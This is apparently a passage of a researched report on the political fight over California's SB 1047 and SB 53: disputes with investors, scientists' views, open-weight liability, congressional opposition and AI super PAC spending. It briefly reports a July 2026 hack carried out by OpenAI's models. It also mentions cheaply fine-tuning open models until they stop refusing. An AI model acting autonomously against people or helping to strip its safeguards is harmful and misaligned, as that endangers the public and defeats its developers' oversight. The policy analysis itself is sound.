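On 1 July 2024 Wiener wrote to both firms to correct what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". Wiener (2024) said he had asked Y Combinator for advice in 2023 and was still waiting for detailed suggestions. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August in a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The table lists their main disagreements, apart from those about open-weight models.

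| Question | Wiener, 1 July | Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August |
|---|---|---|
| Could developers go to prison? | Only for knowingly lying to the state | Executives would have to swear to uncertain forecasts, and the risk would deter development |
| Would the bill cover startups? | No, only models that cost over $100 million to train | Yes, through fine-tuning, modified copies and thresholds that technology will soon overtake |
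| Would it create new liability? | Very little, since victims can already sue any developer | Yes: new duties, large fines and shutdown orders |
| Would companies leave? | Leaving would not help, because the bill applies to anyone doing business in California | The bill does not say that, so companies could escape it by moving |
| Is the bill too vague? | The thresholds for computation and cost make its scope clear | It does not explain "reasonable assurance" or parts of its definition of AI |
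| Must developers be able to shut down models they no longer control? | No | Yes, because the text exempts only derivatives outside their control |

The text the Assembly committee printed in June settles most of these disputes, and Orrick's 19 July summary describes the same thresholds and perjury clause.

### The risk of prison

Y Combinator's letter falsely said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The June text of SB 1047 required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company was complying. The certificate had to describe the harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the safety plan would fail to prevent them. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California, as Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* pointed out,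 but a person commits it only by stating something they know to be false. An executive who honestly failed to foresee a disaster would not have committed perjury, and ordinary programmers would not have had to sign the certificate.

Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful and much milder version of Y Combinator's claim. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but argued that executives would have to decide which risks to mention and might face prosecution for leaving out a remote one. It expected their lawyers to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. Lawyers probably would have padded the certificates, which was a reason to write a different rule.

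The National Venture Capital Association described the perjury clause more accurately in an August letter, as "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model's capabilities" (NVCA 2024). The legislature removed the clause later that month.

### The reach to small firms

Wiener was slightly wrong to say that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. As Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed out, the June text also covered models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, whatever the cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, so this rule would have affected few startups. The August amendments added a minimum fine-tuning cost of $10 million.

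The firm's other arguments on this point were mostly mistaken. It said early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million, but its evidence was that several had raised more than that from investors. The bill counted only the cost of computation for a single model. A startup could raise $100 million, spend it on salaries and several smaller models, and never be covered by the bill.

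It also said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the June text defined a developer as someone who trains a covered model or fine-tunes one above the threshold, so a startup that made smaller changes was not a developer. The duties stayed with the company that trained the original model.

Its letter then said that three existing models, including GPT-4, already exceeded or probably exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. But it compared that threshold with the computation used to train those models from scratch. The threshold for new models was more than three times higher, and Orrick knew of no publicly disclosed model that had passed it.

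The firm's longer-term worry was that computing power grows so fast that ordinary companies would soon cross any fixed threshold. It pointed out that 1990s export controls on supercomputers would cover today's smartphones. This is a good argument against a threshold based on computation alone, but SB 1047 also had a cost threshold, which rose with inflation and which the new state agency could not change. As computation became cheaper, training a model with 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer cover it.

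### Liability, relocation and shutdown

Both letters overstated their case on liability. Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The June text also allowed action over an imminent threat to public safety, and it let the state seek an injunction to prevent harm. Andreessen Horowitz was therefore right that the bill created new liability. Its argument that existing liability was slight is less convincing, because it relied on a rule about purely financial losses between parties to a contract. Victims of a mass-casualty attack would have physical injuries and no contract with the developer.

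Wiener evidently intended the bill to cover companies that left California but kept doing business there, but the June definition of "developer" does not mention the state. The firm argued that courts would therefore presume that the bill did not apply outside California. It also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. That argument is in tension with the claim that out-of-state companies could ignore the bill, though lawyers often make conflicting arguments in case one fails.

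The firm cited Tesla and HP moving their headquarters to Texas, and Apple building a campus in North Carolina, as evidence that companies would leave. None of these decisions involved AI rules. The Chamber's own study found that San Francisco Bay Area startups had received more than half of the world's AI startup funding in 2023, so California's existing regulations had not driven this industry away. The firm had a better example in Europe, where Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products because of EU regulation, though this is stronger evidence that companies would withhold products than that they would relocate.

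The complaint about vagueness was partly justified. The June text did not define "reasonable assurance" except to specify that it did not mean full or practical certainty. But the broad definition of AI was very unlikely to bring in ordinary software, despite what both firms suggested, because a model also had to pass the thresholds.

The dispute about shutdown arose from the bill's wording. The June text required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer", and the firm noticed that only the second phrase mentioned control. However, the text counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy that someone else had downloaded fell under the second phrase, which covered only derivatives the developer controlled. Wiener's reading was better, but he could have avoided the argument with clearer wording.

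The firm offered no replacement wording in its letter, though Wiener had asked for some and Anthropic had sent a long list of amendments ten days earlier. No amendment could have resolved the firm's underlying objection, which was that federal law already prohibits making weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks. SB 1047 was mostly unnecessary if punishing the culprit is enough, but there is a strong case for requiring precautions from the company that built the model if a single attack could kill thousands of people and the culprit might be dead, abroad or impossible to identify.

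In *Lies and deception*, a polemic in favour of the bill, the journalist Garrison Lovely and a co-author accused a16z of "outright lies". They quoted the firm's earlier claim that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for harm, which the bill's text plainly contradicted. They also reported that the firm had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Some of the firm's statements were false, but its August letter also found real faults in the bill and in Wiener's description of it.

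### The letter from "across the ideological spectrum"

On 27 August 2024, the day before the Assembly vote, eight organisations asked Newsom to veto the bill, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They were the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. They wrote that they came "from across the ideological spectrum".

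This description is partly accurate. R Street is a free-market think tank, while Chamber of Progress presents itself as a centre-left voice for the technology industry. But most of the eight represent businesses or campaign for lighter regulation of technology, and none is a union, a consumer group or an AI safety organisation. The letter shows that opposition to the bill crossed political lines, as did support for it.

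The signatories acknowledged that Wiener had amended the bill in good faith, but said it still regulated the development of models when it should have regulated their misuse. They called the harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill concerned models more powerful than any that existed, and the same objection applies to any law meant to prevent a first disaster. They also cited research finding that language models could not acquire new skills independently and so posed no existential threat. Even if that was right, people might still use a model to build weapons, which was the example the signatories had just given in their letter.

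Their most practical point was that the bill measured a model's cost by the "average market prices of cloud compute", which are hard to establish because large customers negotiate private discounts. A developer near the $100 million threshold might not have known whether its model exceeded it. This would have been a problem for a few companies, but it gave little reason to expect the industry to stagnate.

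### Businesses on the other side

Some businesses also supported SB 1047. The Assembly committee's June 2024 register lists the investment firms Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures in support, along with small technology companies such as Elicit, AE Studio, Depict.ai and General Agents. A coalition of startups, labs and other groups told the committee that the bill set "clear standards" for developers of the largest models.

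These supporters were far fewer than the startups that signed Y Combinator's letter, and nothing suggests they were typical, but their support undermines Lowe's claim that the letter represented "the voice of 'Little Tech' in California". SB 1047 offered companies that would never train a covered model possible access to CalCompute and some assurance about the models they relied on, but it might also have left them with fewer of those models to choose from. Founders could reasonably disagree about whether the benefits outweighed that risk.

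Besides technology associations, the registered opponents include the California Land Title Association, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply equipment for roadworks. It is hard to see how a frontier model bill would have harmed these three groups. They may have feared the precedent or routinely joined the Chamber's coalition.

### From lobbying to elections

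After the veto of SB 1047, Martin Casado, an a16z partner and one of the bill's loudest critics, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate about regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). His firm's founders soon took a leading role in that debate again. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly and business associations were opposing it less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047, a new political network called Leading the Future launched with around $100 million.

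Leading the Future works through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, presumably including SB 53. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors.

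A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go towards elections. This condition limits election spending less than it might seem to, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

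The two networks fought hardest over a New York congressional seat. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, was running in the Democratic primary. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, though Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. The earlier *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the industry's committees as trying to punish lawmakers who push for state AI rules, and this race fits that description well.

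Bores lost in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not much of a victory for opponents of regulation. Legislators elsewhere could still conclude that writing an AI safety law might attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, though they could also note that the other side had spent nearly twice as much.

Leading the Future was more cautious after that. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where money makes little difference to the result but may earn some goodwill. According to Sledge, only 5% of direct spending across both networks had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises a watchdog's allegation that this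 broke federal disclosure rules.

The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost, regardless of which network had supported them. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

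## AI scientists and open-source developers on both sides

Prominent AI scientists disagreed about SB 1047. Of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and Yann LeCun opposed it. Other supporters included Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons. Other opponents included Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, and Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team. The scientists' opposition helped Andreessen Horowitz and other investors, who had an obvious financial interest in defeating the bill.

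In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener's office pointed out that Hinton and Bengio are the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Citations are a good measure of influence on research, but they don't reliably show how well someone can forecast disasters or interpret bills.

### Li's essay and the replies

Li (2024) argued on 6 August in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* that SB 1047 would do the most damage to universities, the public sector and small companies. She wrote that developers cannot foresee every use of a model, so they would become defensive if the law held them responsible for misuse. She also expected programmers to hesitate to build on a model with a "kill switch", because its maker could delete the model. Academics, who already have far less data and computing power than companies, would then lose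 the open-weight models their students learn on.

The next day, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership*, told Newsom and the leaders of both houses that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They stressed that it demanded little, since developers would not need a licence and would assess their own risks. Nor did the bill impose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it has been. But they did not want to rely on voluntary promises when companies had large incentives to break them.

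Bengio answered Li in the same magazine on 15 August. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) agreed that AI needed a "moonshot mentality", but thought a moonshot also needed rigorous safety protocols. He wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework", which is hard to reconcile with his praise in the same essay for a bill that relied on self-assessment. The annual third-party audits in the final text partly resolve this inconsistency.

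Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of the AI industry, also replied to Li, in *Dear Fei-Fei*. He pointed out that the bill asked developers to guard against a short list of extreme harms, a much smaller task than predicting every use. He added that a company able to spend $100 million on training a model was hardly "little tech".

Li had partly anticipated this objection. She accepted that academic models fell below the threshold, but argued that universities would cross it if they received a fairer share of AI investment. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, told Goldman that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers might also train covered models. They might, but a consortium with $100 million for computing could probably afford a safety plan, and its model would be no less dangerous than a company's.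 Li's stronger argument was that academics depend on models that large companies publish. If the bill discouraged those companies from publishing, universities would suffer even if it didn't cover their own models.

### How likely a catastrophe was

The four supporters wrote that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to require testing and precautions, and that some might emerge within years, but they gave no numerical estimate. Researchers at seven University of California campuses signed a statement against the bill, as did graduate students and postdocs from Stanford and the University of Southern California. The California Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed the bill, quoted them in its newsletter as saying that the bill's benefits were "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" (CalChamber, 2024).

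The researchers objected partly because they doubted that anyone could yet forecast AI risks or assess a model's capabilities scientifically. This was a serious problem for SB 1047, which relied on developers to test their own models, because a company could pass a bad test without learning anything. But tests that poor can't show that a model is safe either. The researchers' doubts are therefore at least as good a reason to do more work on testing as to leave developers alone.

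Bengio and his co-signatories argued that if the risks were science fiction, as some investors claimed, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument works for liability, since a company pays nothing for a disaster that never happens, but not for safety plans, tests and audits, which would have cost money whether or not the risks were real.

Wiener's office cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted their field to give safety a higher priority and 73% expressed "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. Many researchers therefore shared Hinton and Bengio's worries about AI. But the figures do not measure support for SB 1047, and a researcher could share those worries and still think it was a bad bill.

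The supporters wrote that AI agents acting without human direction would compound the danger. The hack by OpenAI's models in July 2026 made that warning harder to dismiss, though it fell far short of the mass casualties described in the bill.

### Regulating models or their uses

Ng's main objection was that legislators should regulate products that use AI rather than the underlying technology. In *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (TIME, 2024), he compared AI to an electric motor, whose maker can't control whether it goes into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. His argument did not depend on how likely a catastrophe was. Jeremy Howard, an open-source developer, made a similar proposal in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), suggesting rules for AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

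Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) made a different comparison in a letter to Wiener, writing that the developer of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a research group that trains open models.

This example is weak because a word processor contributes almost nothing to a kidnapping; a handwritten note works just as well. SB 1047 excluded harms that a model did not materially enable and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The hard case is a model that gives a criminal an ability they would not otherwise have.

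Rules on uses work well for hospitals and banks, because regulators can find them and they want to stay in business. They also suit the examples Ng praised, a Senate bill for victims of deepfake pornography and federal action against fake product reviews. They are much less likely to restrain a terrorist. And if a model causes damage while acting on its own, a case SB 1047 also covered, there may be no user to regulate. Bengio and his allies therefore had the stronger argument on catastrophic harm.

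Bengio compared AI to medicines, aircraft, cars and electrical appliances, all of which must meet safety rules before they reach the public. His comparisons also have a weakness, because AI regulators lack the decades of accidents that regulators of those products can learn from. A general duty to take care with AI is therefore easier to justify than detailed technical standards.

Li also complained that SB 1047 did nothing about bias or deepfakes, which were already hurting people. Wiener told Goldman that other bills were dealing with these and that "you can't do everything in one bill". His answer seems sufficient, because a state can regulate both models and their uses, as California was doing.

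### When a stranger modifies a published model

The open-source developers' most difficult objection concerned what happens after a company publishes a model. Suppose a company spends $150 million on computation to train a covered model, teaches it to refuse requests for help with weapons, and publishes its parameters. A stranger downloads a copy and fine-tunes it until it stops refusing. Someone then uses that copy to plan an attack that kills hundreds of people. The company could not see the change and cannot recall the copy.

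According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a committed person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that keeps its model's parameters private can watch for misuse and block accounts.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard proposed distinguishing between releasing a model, which means making its parameters and code available, and deploying it, which means running it as part of a working system. In the example, the company released the model and somebody else deployed it. Howard thought that SB 1047's failure to define these terms caused many of its problems.

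Under the final text of SB 1047, responsibility for a model that someone other than its developer had modified depended on how much that person spent modifying it. The table is based on the copy of the bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

| What the stranger does | Who has the developer's duties |
|---|---|
| Runs or shares an unmodified copy | The original company |
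| Fine-tunes it for $10 million or less | The original company, though the wording is unclear |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations | The original company |
| Fine-tunes it for more than $10 million, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | The stranger, as developer of a new covered model |

The unclear case is also the most likely one. The bill defined a "covered model derivative" to include copies fine-tuned for more than $10 million, but did not mention copies fine-tuned for less. A copy modified for $2.50 therefore seems to be neither a derivative nor a new covered model. This was probably a drafting mistake. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which is favourable to the bill, treats any modified version as a derivative and says that anyone who spends less than $10 million on modifications has no obligations. A court could also have held the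 company responsible by finding that its original model had materially enabled the attack.

Before publishing the model, the company would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. It would also have had to consider in its testing what later modifications might do. If it had done this properly, the attack alone would not have put it in breach.

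The company's legal risk would therefore have depended largely on what the model could do without its safeguards. The company would have had little to fear if the model was then no more useful to an attacker than a library. But if the model offered real help with a biological weapon, and anyone could cheaply remove its safeguards, a court might well have found publishing it unreasonable. SB 1047 could have kept the most dangerous open-weight models from being published, even though it did not ban open-weight models in general.

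Bengio accepted this consequence. He called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not see it as "an end in itself". He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This broke the developer's terms of use, but nobody could withdraw the model. Ng emphasised the loss to the public, since academics use open models to find safety problems and suggest fixes. Both points are sound, and which matters more depends on how dangerous the model is.

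Li's fear of a kill switch was mostly misplaced. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already assured developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The wording that month was clumsy enough for Andreessen Horowitz to dispute it, and Brookings called Li's claim ambiguous, which seems fair. The August amendments settled the matter by limiting the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer", so the company in the example would not have needed a way to turn off the stranger's copy.

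Ng made a less excusable error about the duty to protect models from misuse and unsafe modification. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he quoted the duty as applying to "all covered model derivatives", followed by an ellipsis. Where he put the ellipsis, the final text says "controlled by the developer", and the committee's June summary contains the same limit. Under that limit, a company does not have to protect copies that other people hold, which was the obligation that worried open-source developers.

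He was more persuasive when he argued that a jury might find a developer's safeguards unreasonable several years later, even if they had seemed reasonable at the time. The August amendments did not remove this risk, because they made reasonable care the bill's central standard. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, added in *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* that companies would copy each other's safety practices to protect themselves in court, and that new methods would look legally risky.

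Supporters replied that juries could already judge developers this way under negligence law. This is a good answer for lawsuits by victims, but the bill would also have let the Attorney General seek large fines, which gave companies more reason to be cautious about publishing a model.

Wiener cited the $10 million threshold and the limits on the shutdown duty as evidence that he had listened to open-source developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Not all of them were satisfied. Ng called some of the revisions "less bad", and Mozilla (2024) still warned of serious harm to open source after the final vote. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, said the changes had reduced the harm to open source, but compliance would still be a significant burden and he was not sure the benefits were worth it.

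### Commercial ties

Li had founded an AI startup, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz. TIME's report on the supporters' letter described it as a $1 billion company, and Fortune (2024) later reported that it had raised $230 million. Lovely complained in *With Newsom’s veto, Big Tech beats democracy* that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited Li's essay had mentioned the connection. The essay's author note describes her only as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI".

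Fortune should have disclosed the connection, just as it told readers that Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's reply. But the bill would have covered a World Labs model only if the company spent almost half of the $230 million on computation for it, so Li's direct interest was probably small. An investor is also unlikely to have given her the argument about universities.

LeCun signed *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* as a professor at New York University, leaving out that he was also chief AI scientist at Meta, which had its own open-weight models to protect. The letter had 228 signatories by mid-September. Three Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, headed the list, so Russell's university was divided. Two Andreessen Horowitz partners and the chief technology officer of the firm's cryptocurrency arm also signed.

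Andreessen Horowitz also seems to have influenced the wording of the professors' veto letter. It contains almost the same sentence about "a downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses as the firm's own open letter, which Goldman quoted in July. The professors may have agreed with all of it, but their letter was not an independent academic assessment of the bill.

TIME noted that Ng ran an investment fund and chaired two companies. He accused some companies with proprietary models of lobbying for rules to hinder free competitors. The accusation does not fit SB 1047 very well, since OpenAI and Google both sold proprietary models and objected to the bill.

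Opponents made similar accusations against the bill's supporters. One signatory of the veto letter wrote that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill. The comment names nobody, but it sounds like the charge against Dan Hendrycks over Gray Swan. It does not obviously apply to Hinton, Bengio, Russell or Lessig.

Some supporters disagreed with organisations they had worked for or movements they belonged to. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* backed the bill, although OpenAI, his former employer, opposed it. He said that the company had never offered him equity. Lessig was a leading figure in the free culture movement, which promotes the open sharing of creative work, so his support was unlikely to reflect hostility to openness. His *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024) defended the bill two days after the Assembly passed it. Axios reported that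 he joined other academics in early September in calling it a "solid step forward" that did not address every risk.

### SB 53

The scientists' positions on SB 1047 don't reliably show what they would think of SB 53. The 2025 law has no shutdown requirement and doesn't make a developer liable for failing to take reasonable care over a copy of its model that someone else has modified, so it avoids the open-source objections that Li raised. But it still regulates models, which was Ng's main complaint about SB 1047. Supporters of SB 1047 also had reasons to be disappointed, since SB 53 is much weaker and Hinton had asked for "legislation with real teeth".

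Li had ended her essay by offering to work with Wiener on a better law, and she later co-led the working group that Newsom convened after the veto. Another Stanford computer scientist, Clark Barrett, who co-directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety, backed SB 53. A press release for the bill, which Economic Security California Action co-sponsored, quoted him calling it "a positive step" towards balancing progress with prudence. Barrett had not signed the August 2024 letter, so his support is not evidence that any of its four signatories, or any of their best-known opponents, had changed their minds.

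## Democrats in Congress and the argument for federal rules

On 7 August 2024, the day after Li published her essay against SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren of San José wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. As ranking member, Lofgren was the most senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. By 16 August, seven more California Democrats in the House had joined her in opposing it, as had Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker. Wiener was also a Democrat, as was the governor who would decide whether to sign the bill, and Democrats held large majorities in the state legislature.

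Members of Congress seldom intervene in state legislation. Lofgren told Wiener in a letter that she "rarely" contacted the state legislature (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), and Grande (2024) called it a "rare step" in *House Rep. Wants Calif. To Pump Brakes On AI Safety Bill*. When eight members wrote to Newsom a week later, they conceded that it was "somewhat unusual for us, as sitting Members of Congress", Government Technology reported. Nobody seems to have counted earlier cases, but the members are probably right, since they were admitting that they had stepped outside their usual role.

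### Lofgren's letter

Lofgren mainly objected that SB 1047 relied on science that did not exist yet. Researchers had no standard test for whether a model could cause a critical harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, had not yet produced the guidance that she said companies would have to follow. Anthropic had raised a similar problem two weeks earlier, but Lofgren wanted the legislature to set the whole bill aside for further study.

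She also thought the bill dealt with the wrong harms, writing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Li had made much the same complaint. But SB 1047 did not have to cover every harm, since it was one of roughly 50 AI bills before the legislature that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*.

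Lofgren cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which recommended that the government leave open-weight models unrestricted for now and monitor them for emerging risks. The report is good evidence against banning open-weight models, but SB 1047 did not ban them. The report is weaker evidence against requiring safety plans and incident reports, because a government that wants to monitor risks needs companies to report them.

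Lofgren shared Li's mostly misplaced fear of kill switches, and wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". Startups that use a model on the developer's own servers already run this risk without the bill, because the developer can cut them off.

She ended by warning that companies could leave California, a warning OpenAI later cited, but she supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. Wiener replied four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that innovation and public safety were complementary and that he disagreed with several of her claims.

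### The letter of the eight

Eight California Democrats signed the letter to Newsom on 15 August: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, J. Luis Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters and Lofgren. They urged him to veto the bill if it reached him. Their warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere repeated a sentence from Lofgren's letter word for word, so she or her staff probably wrote much of the joint letter.

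On the same day, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with the large amendments that Anthropic and others had sought, so part of the letter was out of date almost as soon as Newsom received it. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, that the amendments had improved the bill but the Assembly should still reject it. The other six did not sign this second letter.

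Lofgren and Eshoo repeated the joint letter's argument that the best way to stop someone from making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon was to control the physical tools, under federal rules. California could not stop a person in another state from publishing a modified model, which Californians could then download. The argument for physical controls is reasonable for weapons that need rare materials or equipment, but such controls do not help with cyberattacks, which SB 1047 also covered and which need little more than a computer.

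They also worried that the bill would entrench large AI companies, because if only a few firms had to comply, those firms might gain influence over the regulators. They suggested finding ways for small firms to "safely comply with the same requirements as large firms". This seems unlikely to have helped startups, whose investors were complaining that the bill might apply to them at all.

In the most important part of the letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo argued that the federal interest in frontier AI was large enough for states to defer, because AI affected the whole country's competition with China and only the federal government could negotiate international rules. They did not think states should always defer, and pointed out that they had defended California's privacy laws and its special powers over air pollution against federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal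 law.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice replied to the eight members and Pelosi in *Setting the Record Straight*, calling it surprising that a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would obstruct a state. That gridlock was the weak point in their argument, because Wiener and Anthropic also preferred federal rules and the main disagreement was over whether California should wait for them. Lofgren and Eshoo mentioned that Congress and federal agencies were considering further rules, but they named no bill that would have put safety duties on frontier model developers, and as members of the minority they could not have passed one on their own.

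Lofgren and Eshoo praised CalCompute, the whistleblower protections and the new public reporting requirements in the amended SB 1047. SB 53 consists roughly of those three parts, which suggests that the two would have objected much less to its contents. They might still have opposed it, since their view that states should defer to Congress applies to it as well.

### Pelosi and Breed

In her statement of 16 August, Pelosi said that many in Congress viewed the bill as "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to the copy on Longterm Wiki. She pointed to the House's bipartisan task force on AI and to the letters from Lofgren and the eight members. Both letters predated the amendments, so her statement rested largely on criticism of an older text. The Los Angeles Times reported that she also called the bill "more harmful than helpful".

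She repeated the criticism on the radio after the Assembly passed the bill, and said that California, as the birthplace of AI, had a responsibility to get the law right (KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*). That claim is somewhat at odds with the view that California should leave the subject to Congress.

London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener, also opposed the bill. In an open letter, she asked for more work with industry, government and community groups before any legislation, and warned against "unnecessary bureaucracy". In the parts KQED quoted, she objected to the process and the burden on business, whether or not Congress acted. Breed was running for re-election that autumn in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, which may have influenced her, though this is an inference.

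### Why they intervened

Documents support three explanations: the members thought Congress should regulate frontier AI, they trusted the federal work on standards, and they had taken advice from academics. Two others, pressure from donors and rivalry over Pelosi's seat, are mostly inferred.

The best-supported explanation is that these members believed AI rules should be federal. Lofgren and Eshoo had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the Science Committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 with AI risks as a major focus. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Lofgren said again that the issue "should be handled at the federal level", in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). A strong California law would also have made the members' own committees less important, which gave them an institutional interest in this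 belief, though they may still have held it sincerely.

A closely related reason was their trust in federal standards. Lofgren and Eshoo said their 2020 law had led to NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and they had worked to fund testing facilities at the agency. They had followed this work closely and knew how unfinished it was, so it was natural for them to think that California was trying to enforce standards before anyone had written them.

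The academic advice is documented but selective. In their notes, Lofgren and Eshoo cited testimony by the linguist Emily Bender, a sceptic about AI's abilities, and a paper arguing that the sudden new abilities researchers had seen in language models were an illusion caused by how the researchers measured them. They did not cite Hinton, Bengio or Russell, who had written to the state's leaders in support of the bill on the day of Lofgren's first letter. They said they had relied "in no small part" on the Science Committee's Democratic staff, whose memo on the amendments they attached. Experts had therefore informed their view, but the evidence is also consistent with the two members having made up their minds before looking for experts.

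Lofgren and Khanna also voiced concern for local industry. Lofgren called technology the "economic engine" of California's prosperity and singled out the Bay Area, and Khanna warned that the bill would punish entrepreneurs, according to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. There is no public evidence that any donor asked for a letter, although Silicon Valley politicians do raise money from people who opposed the bill. Only Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented Silicon Valley. The other five came from San Diego, the Los Angeles area, Orange County and the Sacramento suburbs, where few frontier developers have offices.

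At least one business group followed the politicians. Two days after Lofgren wrote to Wiener, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) applauded her and announced that it was joining the opposition, repeating her point about missing standards in nearly the same words. CalChamber also publicised her letter that day, next to Li's criticism. Support from a Democratic expert on AI was more useful to these groups than support from another trade association would have been.

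The last explanation applies only to Pelosi. Wiener was widely expected to run for her San Francisco seat when she retired, and Politico reported that he might face her daughter. Pelosi said her position had nothing to do with elections and said of Politico, "They don't know what they're talking about." The theory cannot explain why Lofgren and the others, who had no obvious interest in who would succeed Pelosi, acted before she did. It might help explain why Pelosi, who had no committee role on AI, added her own statement. But given her ties to the region and her trust in Lofgren, she could easily have opposed the bill anyway.

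### How the state's Democrats voted

Democrats in Sacramento mostly ignored their colleagues in Washington. The vote totals do not show how each legislator voted, but comparing them with the size of each party narrows the possibilities.

| Vote | Result | Democrats and Republicans in office | What this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate, May 2024 | 32–1 | 32 and 8 | At most one Republican voted No |
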